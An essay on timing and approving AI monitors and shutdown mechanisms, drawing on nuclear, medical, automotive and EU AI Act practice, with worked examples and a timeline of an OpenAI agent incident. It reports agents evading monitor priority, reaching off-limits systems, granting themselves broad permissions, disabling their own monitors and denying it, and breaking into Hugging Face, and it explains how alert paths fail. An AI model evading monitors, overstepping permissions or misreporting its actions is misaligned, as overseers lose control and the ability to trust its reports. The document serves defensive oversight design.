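The response can also get slower even when the monitor notices the problem. OpenAI's system gives each problem a priority, and only the highest one pages the security team. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in a reconstruction of the company's systems and hide it from the monitors, Astra had some success at avoiding the top priority. If a case that should page someone at once goes into a slower queue, the escalation time measured for urgent alerts no longer applies to it.

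There is a case for being less worried, because the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Without that instruction, Astra seems to behave better than Sol. In tests with decoy targets, Sol tried to reach off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious acts by Astra and 73 by Sol. The monitor could have missed more of Astra's acts, but that would explain the whole difference only if it caught Astra's acts less than half as often as Sol's.

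Other tests were less favourable. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

A better-behaved model acts badly less often, but response time matters only after a bad act has begun, when the operator depends on the monitor to recognise it. Transformer reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said monitorability "has no good substitute now". An operator moving from Sol to Astra should therefore measure the detection rate again, even if the monitor is the same.

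### Changes around the monitored model

Developers also replace the model inside the monitor. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. The later Astra tests used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Replacing the model doesn't change the log, the stop order or the credentials, but the operator has to measure the checking time and detection rate again.

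This is the easiest of the four changes to test. Without running any live agents, the operator can run the same stored traces through the old and new monitors overnight and compare their times and verdicts.

If the agent and the monitor change together, all four combinations of old and new agent with old and new monitor are worth running. Suppose the old pair takes 40 seconds, the new agent with the old monitor takes 80, and the old agent with the new monitor takes 41. Then the new agent causes nearly all of the slowdown, and going back to the old monitor wouldn't help.

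New hardware has the opposite effect to a new model. It changes the monitor's response times but hardly affects its verdicts. Shire and Kim ran one model on two generations of Nvidia chips. The internal activity matched exactly in only one of the 17 layers they checked, yet the false-alarm rates differed by less than 0.3%. An operator can probably keep the detection results after a brief check on stored examples, but has to measure the speed again.

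Changes in serving software need a similar check. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) evaluates probes under different batch sizes and numerical precisions, and compares each result with the one from the setting in which the probe was trained. An operator can do the same with the settings the live service uses.

Faster servers also speed up the agent, which can shorten the time limit. An upgrade could therefore leave the operator worse off even if it makes every part of the monitor faster.

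A new tool leaves most of the monitor's evidence intact but adds new ways to cause harm. The operator has to check that the tool's actions appear in the log when they start and that the system can interrupt them, and find out how long the tool's keys stay valid. For example, an agent that gains a database export may start a job that runs for ten minutes despite the usual 30-second maximum.

Permissions can change without anyone deciding to change them. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks and fix them. OpenAI reports that Astra gave the helper every available permission in three connected systems, turned off approval for individual actions and scheduled it to run. Nobody would have done a change impact analysis, because nobody knew the permissions had changed. A program outside the agent's control should compare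 the agent's current permissions with the approved list and block any additions.

### Does the nuclear argument hold?

Nuclear plants may stop timing a sensor if any serious slowdown would also change something that routine checks, such as calibration, detect. For an AI monitor, the closest equivalent to calibration is a test on stored examples with known verdicts. A monitor with a long queue would pass this test because it reaches the same verdicts, only later. The nuclear argument therefore fails here, just as calibration misses a wrong damping setting that delays a sensor's reading without changing its final value.

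A monitor, however, is much easier to time than a pressure sensor. It can record the start and end of every check, so most slowdowns would appear in its log, but not all. A record that never reaches the monitor leaves no times, and an alert with too low a priority can pass through every stage at normal speed and then wait in the wrong queue. The log also consists mostly of harmless work, which seldom reaches the slower stages that a real attack would go through.

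Routine checks can also measure the wrong thing. In the first group of updates Shire and Kim studied, a check based on AUC flagged only 2% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. A check that estimated the false-alarm rate from stored harmless prompts flagged 92% of them and correctly passed 90% of the others. So a routine check can reveal this fault, as the condition in IEEE 338 requires, but only if someone has designed it to.

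An FMEA works reasonably well for the log, the gate and the stop order, which are ordinary software. The NRC's advice to include faults that slow a processor without stopping it applies directly to a crowded GPU.

FMEA works much less well for the monitored model. Engineers developed it for parts that wear out, such as seals, which leak just as much while a technician is watching. A model may change its behaviour when it is observed. In one evaluation, Astra shortened its reasoning disproportionately when told about a monitor. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs in 41% of its own samples at one high reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

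This affects the detection rate much more than the timing. A scripted theft runs the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so testers can still time the stop. But they can't be sure that the model, left to itself, would steal the way the script does.

Engineers can add behaviour they have already seen to an FMEA, such as splitting a token to get it past a scanner, but not failures nobody has thought of. OpenAI found that its long-running model failed in ways its earlier evaluations hadn't captured. Previous models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It also once ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, apparently because several had got stuck. The command timed out, but if it had worked and the monitor's logging program had been among those processes, the model would have switched off its own surveillance while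 trying to fix a technical problem.

Similarity analysis is also difficult because two models with the same size and almost the same design, like the two Mistral versions above, can give very different results with the same probe. The NRC's caution about new technology applies too, because an AI model has almost no operating record when it is released.

The nuclear method's test with a deliberately damaged part does carry over well. OpenAI did something similar when it told Astra to sabotage its systems, removed that instruction from the trace and checked whether the monitors detected the sabotage. Almost none got past a monitor that had access to everything and was set to catch as much as possible, though that setting also produced more false alarms. An operator can run such a test on every new model without knowing why it might misbehave.

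### A worked example

Suppose an agent issues refunds through a payment system that limits it to $500 a minute. The company is willing to lose $1,000, so the agent must be stopped within 120 seconds. A classifier passes suspicious traces to an automatic investigator, which can order a stop without human approval. With the old model, the system met the limit with 42 seconds to spare. The company now wants to switch to a new model, whose traces are about twice as long. All the figures are invented.

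| Segment | Old model | New model | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 2 s | 2 s | reused the figure, because the payment system writes the log |
| Classifier | 1 s | 1 s | measured the time again and reset the threshold |
| Investigator | 40 s | 80 s | measured again, because it has twice as much to read |
| Stop order | 5 s | 5 s | reused the figure, because the gate enforces it |
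| Running actions | 30 s | 30 s | reused the figure, because the system kills any action after 30 seconds |
| Total | 78 s | 118 s | |

The time limit also still applies, because the payment system caps refunds regardless of which model requests them. On paper, the new model passes with 2 seconds to spare.

The company shouldn't accept this yet. The 80 seconds is the slowest of ten runs, so there is just 40% confidence that the investigator finishes within that time in at least 95% of cases. The old figure might have been equally uncertain, but the investigator would have had to take more than twice as long to break the limit. Now an increase of just over 2 seconds, less than 3%, would break it.

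The runs may also have taken place when traffic was light. If the new model raises the investigator's load from 80% to 95% of capacity, the average wait could grow by several seconds. The 9-second increase in the queue example would bring the total here to 127 seconds.

The other four segments take 38 seconds, which leaves the investigator at most 82. If those four figures are true maximums, 59 runs, all at or below 82 seconds, would give a 95/95 bound within the limit, provided the company does them at random times and under the load the new model produces. If one run takes 97 seconds, the total for that run is 135 seconds and the new model fails.

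The company could then set a 60-second deadline for the investigator to clear a flagged trace, after which the agent stops automatically. This reduces the total to 98 seconds. The company could instead lower the cap to $400 a minute, which raises the time limit to 150 seconds and makes even the 97-second run acceptable. The lower cap slows legitimate refunds on busy days, so the deadline is probably better if few harmless traces take longer than a minute to clear.

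Neither option helps if the classifier no longer recognises fraudulent refunds. Before the switch, the company also has to stage some in the new model's style and count how many the classifier and the investigator catch.

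## Getting components, methods and changes approved in advance

The company in the refund example decided for itself which figures it could reuse with a new model. In some industries, a manufacturer can instead agree in advance with a regulator on which changes it may make and which tests each must pass. TSTF-569 is one version of this, since the NRC approved a method rather than a particular sensor. The rules for medical devices, cars and AI systems work differently.

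### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it several times a year. In 2022, Congress therefore provided for *predetermined change control plans*. The maker describes future changes in its application, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry them out without applying again.

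The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

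The device has to keep its intended use, and the maker can't release a change that fails its test.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper includes an example of what such a plan allows. Software in an intensive care unit monitors a patient's vital signs and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the maker may retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided it detects real emergencies at least as well as before. If the maker then discovers that the software can give 15 minutes' warning and wants to advertise this, it needs a new review, because doctors would start to rely on a warning time that the FDA has never examined.

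A pass mark in such a plan can be a time. Here is an invented plan for the refund agent, whose investigator had to finish within 82 seconds:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Replace the investigator's model with a newer one from the same supplier. The agent, its tools and the gate stay as they are. |
| Modification protocol | Time 59 runs at random hours under normal load, all of which must finish within 82 seconds. Stage 200 fraudulent refunds, of which the system must catch at least 190. Keep the old model ready for a month. |
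| Impact assessment | A model that reasons for longer could create a queue at busy times, so the company also repeats the runs at the busiest hour. |

The company might use this plan many times after the regulator reviews it once. If the company tries six monitors that each fall just short of 95%, the chance that at least one passes its 59 runs is about 26%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require 93 runs per monitor. The plan should therefore limit the number of updates and require a new review after a failure. Otherwise, the company could keep adjusting the model until a version passes by chance.

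Replacing the agent's own model is harder to plan for, because the staged refunds have to resemble the new model's work and nobody knows its style in advance. The plan could still specify how to build the test, for example from 500 traces of the new model doing ordinary tasks. The regulator would then approve a method, as the NRC did.

### Software updates in cars

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates for vehicles in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. Before a manufacturer can get a vehicle type approved, an authority must assess the manufacturer's *software update management system*, meaning its procedures for checking, recording and delivering updates. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years.

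The manufacturer then checks whether each of its updates affects anything the authority approved. A new map for the navigation system usually doesn't, so the manufacturer can release it. An update that makes the brakes respond 40 milliseconds later adds 1.2 metres to the stopping distance of a car travelling at 30 metres per second, so it has to go back to the authority, like any other change to an approved system. The authority may then extend the approval or ask for new tests. The software that matters for the approval also carries an identification number, so an inspector can see whether it has changed.

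In effect, the authority trusts the company to recognise which changes matter, but an AI developer might miss some. For example, a new batch setting on the monitor's servers looks like routine maintenance, so the developer would probably release it without a timing check unless the update procedure included one.

If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous version or reach a safe state. This would be a good requirement for monitors too. An operator who finds that a new monitor takes 12 seconds to respond instead of two needs to restore the old one within minutes.

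### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check against the requirements of the AI Act. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

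A provider could apply these rules to a response time. For example, the documentation for a system that controls a city's water pumps could set a 10-second limit for a stop, list a yearly replacement of the model as a planned change and describe the timing test. If the new model passes the test, the provider has a good argument that the system needs no new assessment. If the stop now takes 14 seconds, the provider can't rely on having planned the change, because the system must still meet the Act's requirements, including the means of interrupting it under Article 14.

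Article 43(4) less clearly covers replacing a model, since that is not the same as a system continuing to learn. The provider would do better to rely on the definition in Article 3(23), which covers any planned change.

For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so any advance approval is a commitment it makes only to itself. A market surveillance authority can still ask to see the documentation later. These rules don't apply to those uses until December 2027.

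### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter requires less of a developer when a new model is *similarly safe or safer* compared with an earlier one. The main reduction is that outside evaluators don't have to test the new model for the risk in question.

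The earlier model, called the *safe reference model*, must generally have been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The new model then has to meet these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
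- No known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

Like the nuclear rule for new sensors, the demand for a fully assessed reference model prevents a long chain of comparisons.

Meeting the conditions would not support a claim about response time. A new model could score slightly lower on every benchmark and still write traces twice as long, which doubled the investigator's time in the refund example. The third condition might cover this, because a slower safeguard can increase the risk, but the developer would have to time the safeguard to know. The rule will also rarely apply to a flagship model, since developers release those because they score higher.

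An operator could still borrow the idea, though, by treating a new model as covered by an old timing test if, on the same sample of tasks, its traces are no longer than the old model's, arrive no more often and raise no more alerts. The monitor would then have no more work than before. The operator would still have to check the detection rate and, if the new model works faster, the time limit.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

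No US agency is responsible for approving AI monitors in advance. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to creating such an approver. It would amend the law that governs the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

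The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, the department would have to issue rules requiring these companies to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the system from producing output
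- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The department must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving essential work to an earlier version. Slowing a system would lengthen its time limit.

The bill sets no response time and no test method. A company that takes six hours to shut down a system would still have all four abilities. The department could add a time limit in its yearly rules, or in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days. The first binding rules are due three months before those standards, so companies might have to show that they can stop their systems before anyone has published guidance on how to test this ability.

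Official verification comes only after an emergency, when a stop that was too slow has already failed to prevent the harm. If the department decides that a serious incident has occurred, it can order a company to act, up to a full shutdown. The company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out the order, and the department then checks this through an audit, the system's data or an inspection.

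The penalties don't encourage speed much either. Defying an emergency order can cost up to $20 million a day, so a company that complied an hour late might face the same maximum as one that took ten hours. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This gives companies a reason to look for faults in their shutdown mechanisms, since they can fix them without being fined. But the exemption doesn't exclude defects first discovered in a real emergency.

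The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as addressing the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began in an internal test with an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. On that reading, the bill would not require anything like Control Room, which stops research jobs inside OpenAI.

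Supporters believe a shutdown requirement would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares the requirement to the brakes that let cars go fast. He expects developers who can stop their agents to ship sooner and win more customers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, disagrees. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warns of a false baseline of safety, in which companies do only what the government asks instead of competing to be safer.

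Thierer's warning applies well to the current bill, because having a switch is an easy standard to meet. The warning would be weaker if each company had to state a time limit for stopping its own system and show by testing that the system meets that limit. Customers could then compare the figures, and a company with a faster stop could advertise it.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which somebody would have to reintroduce it. He will be in a better position to push it in the next Congress, since House Democrats have won a majority and elected him chair of their caucus, according to Broadband Breakfast.

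### Who could approve a method

The other federal proposals focus on the models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release, and again before deploying one they had substantially modified. The review would cover abilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It could take 30 days, or 60 with an extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, whereas a gate that blocks every unreviewed action would keep blocking until the review was done.

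The NSA would examine what a model can do, not how quickly a company can stop it. Sixty days is also a long time for a developer that releases a model every few months, though a change plan like the FDA's could shorten later reviews. For now, federal review is voluntary. According to MeriTalk, President Trump's executive order of 2 June lets developers offer the government early access to their models but explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

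State legislatures have turned to auditors in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The California bill, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state. This would help customers find an auditor, but the auditor would still need a written method to check a response time against. With one, the auditor could choose when the tests run, compare the timestamps with the raw logs, and check that the company hasn't left out any failures.

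The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress on overseeing advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would add audits of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Those audits would be an obvious place to check whether developers can stop the process quickly and reliably.

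Outside evaluators are closer to the evidence. AISI and Apollo Research both tested Astra, but mainly to find out how the model behaves. An evaluator working inside the laboratory could schedule a staged theft without telling the on-call staff, then read the logs directly. That would make the measurement much more credible, but the evaluator couldn't approve the measurement on anyone else's behalf unless a regulator or customer agreed to accept the result.

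Standards bodies are the likeliest source of a method. Their documents so far go only part of the way:

- ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, discusses AI and functional safety. One of its subjects is the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls, which is close to the idea of a gate around an agent. But it is a technical report without binding requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. A successor with requirements is in preparation.
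- ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262. A carmaker can therefore start from an established limit, the fault tolerant time interval. A company that runs coding agents has no equivalent.
- The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act. If one of them included a way to time the stop that Article 14 requires, a provider that followed it could presume that it met that part of the law.

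Companies also cite ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is like the carmaker's certificate for its update procedures. It can show that a company has a process for testing its stops, but not that a particular stop takes 35 seconds.

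The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an industry body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A nuclear industry group wrote TSTF-569, so an AI industry body could work too. But the nuclear group had to submit its method to the NRC, and the AI body would need a similarly independent reviewer.

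None of these candidates appears to have an approved method for verifying how fast an AI monitor leads to a stop. Operators can write and publish their own method, but nobody is obliged to accept the result.

### Does safety-case practice fit frontier AI?

Approvers in the industries discussed earlier usually read a safety case, so AI developers who want advance approval may have to write one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their policies.

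Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out most of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Much of the AI literature instead makes the safety argument at the end, when a finished model has passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft engines are safe because of many decisions made during their design, not because they passed tests.

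OpenAI is more doubtful about how far the older practice carries over. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and expects them to be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

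Both sides have a point, but response times depend on both the stop and the monitor, which raise different problems. A gate that refuses expired permissions is ordinary software with a known limit, and railway engineers would have little trouble writing a safety case for it. OpenAI's doubt applies to the monitor's detection rate, because a new model can behave in ways nobody thought to test. Feakins and colleagues accept that quantitative methods from older industries may not work well for such uncertain systems, but they don't think this justifies skipping the rest of the practice.

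They also point out that engineers in older industries derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards, but AI developers have none to use. The limit for a reactor trip, for example, comes from an accident analysis that the NRC has reviewed. The company based the refund agent's 120-second limit on its own willingness to lose $1,000, and an approver would have no rule for judging whether that was reasonable.

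The British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" offers a partial answer. The owner of a risk has to keep reducing it until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. With the new model, the refund agent's calculated stop time was 118 seconds, just within the limit, so it would meet a simple pass mark. Under the British principle, the company would also have to explain why it hadn't added the 60-second deadline, which would have cut the time to 98 seconds at little cost.

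Some of the criticism seems too strict for this purpose. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system. Yet TSTF-569 is fairly fixed. It prescribes the steps of the analysis and leaves engineers to apply them to each sensor. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a case into parts, such as a separate one for the first stage of training, because the stages affect each other. Railways split their cases, but each station still needs a specific case that puts the parts together. An AI operator who reused the supplier's case for a monitor and never wrote one for the deployment would make the mistake the critics describe.

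Another objection is that safety cases do more harm than good. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks they have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. The danger is real, and safety engineers use the term *paper safety* for a document that exists only to approve what the company has already decided. Putting OpenAI's target of 60 minutes for an alert and a decision in a well-structured safety case would not show that OpenAI can meet it.

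A list of test results is hard to reuse without an argument that connects them to the claims they support. Safety engineers draw diagrams that link each claim to its evidence. For example, the claim "The agent stops within 120 seconds" might be supported by five segment times, each with the conditions under which it holds. When the investigator's model changes, anyone can follow the lines to see which time no longer has support. A change impact analysis needs this information, and an approver can check it without repeating the tests.

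OpenAI now requires any research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case, as Raj reports. If Control Room enforces this rule when a job registers, the rule works as an interlock that checks for the document, since a job without a valid registration gets no model output. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They call for records the agents can't alter, monitoring that misses very little, and alerts that page someone on call and can pause a run automatically before harm occurs. An operator could turn the last requirement into a testable claim by giving each run a time limit.

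OpenAI handles approval internally, naming its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as reviewers for the safety reviews between stages. A nuclear plant also applies TSTF-569 itself, but the NRC approved the method first and can inspect the plant's work. An outsider asked to accept the 35-second figure would want to know how often the stop has worked, but CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many jobs Control Room has terminated or how many interventions followed false alerts.

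## Checking the response time in service

A shutdown mechanism can break or slow down after its approval, and nobody may notice until it has to act. An operator who no longer times every deployment in full therefore needs smaller checks for as long as the agents run. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine into a security gap. In a change impact analysis, the operator might assess each change separately and approve them all.

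### Proof tests

Process engineers use the term *proof test* for a periodic test of a safety function that seldom has to act. It finds faults that would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency. If such faults occur at a steady, low rate and someone repairs them as soon as a test reveals them, then:

share of time broken ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

A shutdown mechanism might break once every two years on average. If it is tested every six months, it will be broken about 12% of the time, compared with about 0.5% if it is tested weekly.

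The test has to record how long the stop takes as well as whether it works, because a stop that has slowed from 35 seconds to ten minutes would still pass a pass-or-fail test. The operator can start a decoy job with the usual tools, order a stop in the usual way, and use a second machine to record when the last script and the last key stop working. None of this needs a person, so running the test every week takes little effort.

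### Planted test alerts

A proof test begins with the stop order, so it can't reveal a monitor that has stopped raising alerts. This happened at OpenAI in October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). An agent instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it hadn't.

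An operator who receives no alerts can't tell whether the agent is behaving well or its alerts are switched off. To find out, the operator can plant a prepared record of a theft in the agent's log and check that an alert arrives. If the operator does this every hour and allows 15 minutes for the alert, they will discover a broken alert path within 75 minutes of the failure.

Each job needs its own planted records, because a central test could pass while one job's alerts are off. The records should look like real ones until they reach the end of the path, or they might skip a queue where real alerts would wait. A filter at the end can remove most of them so they don't wake anyone.

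OpenAI's plans include something similar. Its technical report describes tripwires and automated probers that regularly test whether the controls work.

### Drills with the people on call

An ambiguous incident makes a better drill than an obvious theft. The person on call would stop an obvious theft at once, so the operator would record a shorter judgement time than most real cases take. An ambiguous drill could use an agent in a hacking exercise that probes a machine just outside its assigned range. The operator then records how long the decision took and whether it was right. If the person lets the agent carry on, the drill counts as a missed stop.

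Some drills should take place at night, and in some the first person on call should not answer. A team that runs one drill a month needs almost five years to complete the 59 required for a 95/95 bound, and by then the staff and the monitor will have changed. Drills can expose confusion about who may stop a run, but they can't establish a reliable upper limit on how long human judgement takes.

### Timing logs

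The monitoring software can also record when each segment starts and ends for every real case. An average over finished checks is misleading because it leaves out records that are still waiting. If 1,000 checks took two seconds each and one record has been waiting for three hours, the average is still two seconds. The log should therefore show the age of the oldest unreviewed record.

It helps to set a warning below the allowed time. The refund agent's investigator, for example, had at most 82 seconds, so a warning at 70 would give the company a chance to act before the total exceeds the limit. The company could also compare the number of refunds in the payment system's records with the number the monitor has reviewed. Any difference means some refunds never reached the monitor.

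### Testing a sample of the fleet

These checks cover parts of the path, but delays between the parts show up only in an end-to-end test. An operator with 40 deployments can run that test on a random sample and compare each sampled deployment's response time with its own limit.

Suppose three of the 40 are too slow. The chance that a sample of *n* deployments misses all three is:

(40 − n)/40 × (39 − n)/39 × (38 − n)/38

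If three of the 40 deployments are slow, the chance that 25 tests miss all three is 15/40 × 14/39 × 13/38, or 4.6%. With 24 tests it is 5.7%, which is above the 5% limit for 95% confidence. If more than three are slow, the chance of missing them all is lower. So if all 25 pass, the operator can rule out three or more slow deployments with 95% confidence, but there could still be one or two.

| To rule out, among 40 deployments | Tests needed, all passed |
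|---|---|
| four or more slow ones | 21 |
| three or more | 25 |
| two or more | 31 |
| any at all | 38 |

Sampling saves less than half the work in a fleet this small, but much more in a large one. With 400 deployments, 37 passes are enough to rule out 30 or more slow ones, the same share as three in 40.

If one of the 25 tested deployments fails, the operator can't repair it and count it as a pass, because the untested deployments may have the same fault. A plan designed from the start to allow one failure needs 35 tests.

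The calculation also assumes that a single test will expose a slow deployment. If the three slow deployments exceed their limits only half the time, the chance that all 25 tests pass rises from 4.6% to 32%. Testers can reduce this problem by staging the worst case, as in the first measurement.

The arithmetic works for any mixture of deployments, as long as the operator draws the sample at random. But the result may not be much use if the deployments are very different from each other. Suppose 36 are coding agents and four can make payments. A random sample of 25 leaves out one or two of the payment agents on average, and the two slow deployments that might remain could both be payment agents. It would be better to test all four payment agents and 23 of the coding agents, which is enough to rule out three or more slow ones among the 36. That takes 27 tests instead of 25.

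Deployments belong in one group if they share a monitor version, a gate, a way of issuing keys and an on-call team, and if a late stop would do similar harm in each. A deployment whose team answers alerts in minutes needs a separate sample from one whose team has nobody on duty at night.

A sample also can't include a deployment that isn't on the operator's list. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. An operator who draws the sample from the monitor's records would miss these. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI now continually checks for models running outside the Control Room system. Other operators could look for missing deployments by comparing their list with bills for computing time or with the model provider's records.

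### When to repeat the full measurement

Planned changes go through the change impact analysis. Some events in service should also lead to a full re-test:

- A real response or a drill exceeds the time limit, or a stop fails.
- A proof test takes longer than the allowed time and nobody can explain why.
- An agent does harm before any alert, or does something that no staged attack covered.
- Someone finds a job without monitoring.
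- The number of alerts or the length of the traces goes beyond the range the operator tested.
- A year passes without any of these.

The re-test should cover every deployment that shares the part in question. A slow key server, for example, affects all the agents that get their keys from it, but a confused on-call team affects only the deployments it handles.

### The Hugging Face incident, timed

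OpenAI's technical report includes a timeline of the 2026 incident, with times in UTC. The timeline is a rare record of how long each part of a real response took.

On 26 May, agents in training reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed such access and saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a channel OpenAI had not intended. But the leaders who handled a security incident in July still did not see the significance of those messages.

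On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had also taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

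The agents first obtained secret data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. That afternoon they began running commands on one of its machines, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The intrusion lasted until 13 July.

OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. The next day, they connected the agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

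| Period | Length | What used up the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 27 June | 32 days | escalation: a team had seen the behaviour, but it led to no stop |
| 27 June to 5 July | 8 days | judgement: staff looked into an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 8 July, 00:06, to 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 4½ hours | detection: agents were on the internet again, with no alert |
| 11 July, 04:38, to 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours | detection: still no alert, while the agents broke into Hugging Face |
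| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | escalation and judgement, until the first stop |
| 19 July, 17:37, to 20 July | until the next day | spread of the order: OpenAI blocked all new runs of the evaluation |

About 8 days and 13 hours passed between the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face and the first stop, and 97% of that time came before the alert. A 35-second shutdown would have made no difference to Hugging Face because the agents had finished there six days earlier.

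OpenAI had two weeks from the June alert to prevent the break-in, and more than three days from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July. At first, an ordinary human response would have been fast enough if somebody had recognised the problem and ordered a stop.

On 19 July the limit was much shorter. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents were reading 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. These included credentials for the tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A stop within an hour of the alert would have prevented this, but the first stop came almost three hours too late.

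The end of the response is also hard to date. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A list of everything that has to stop matters as much here as a fast stop order.

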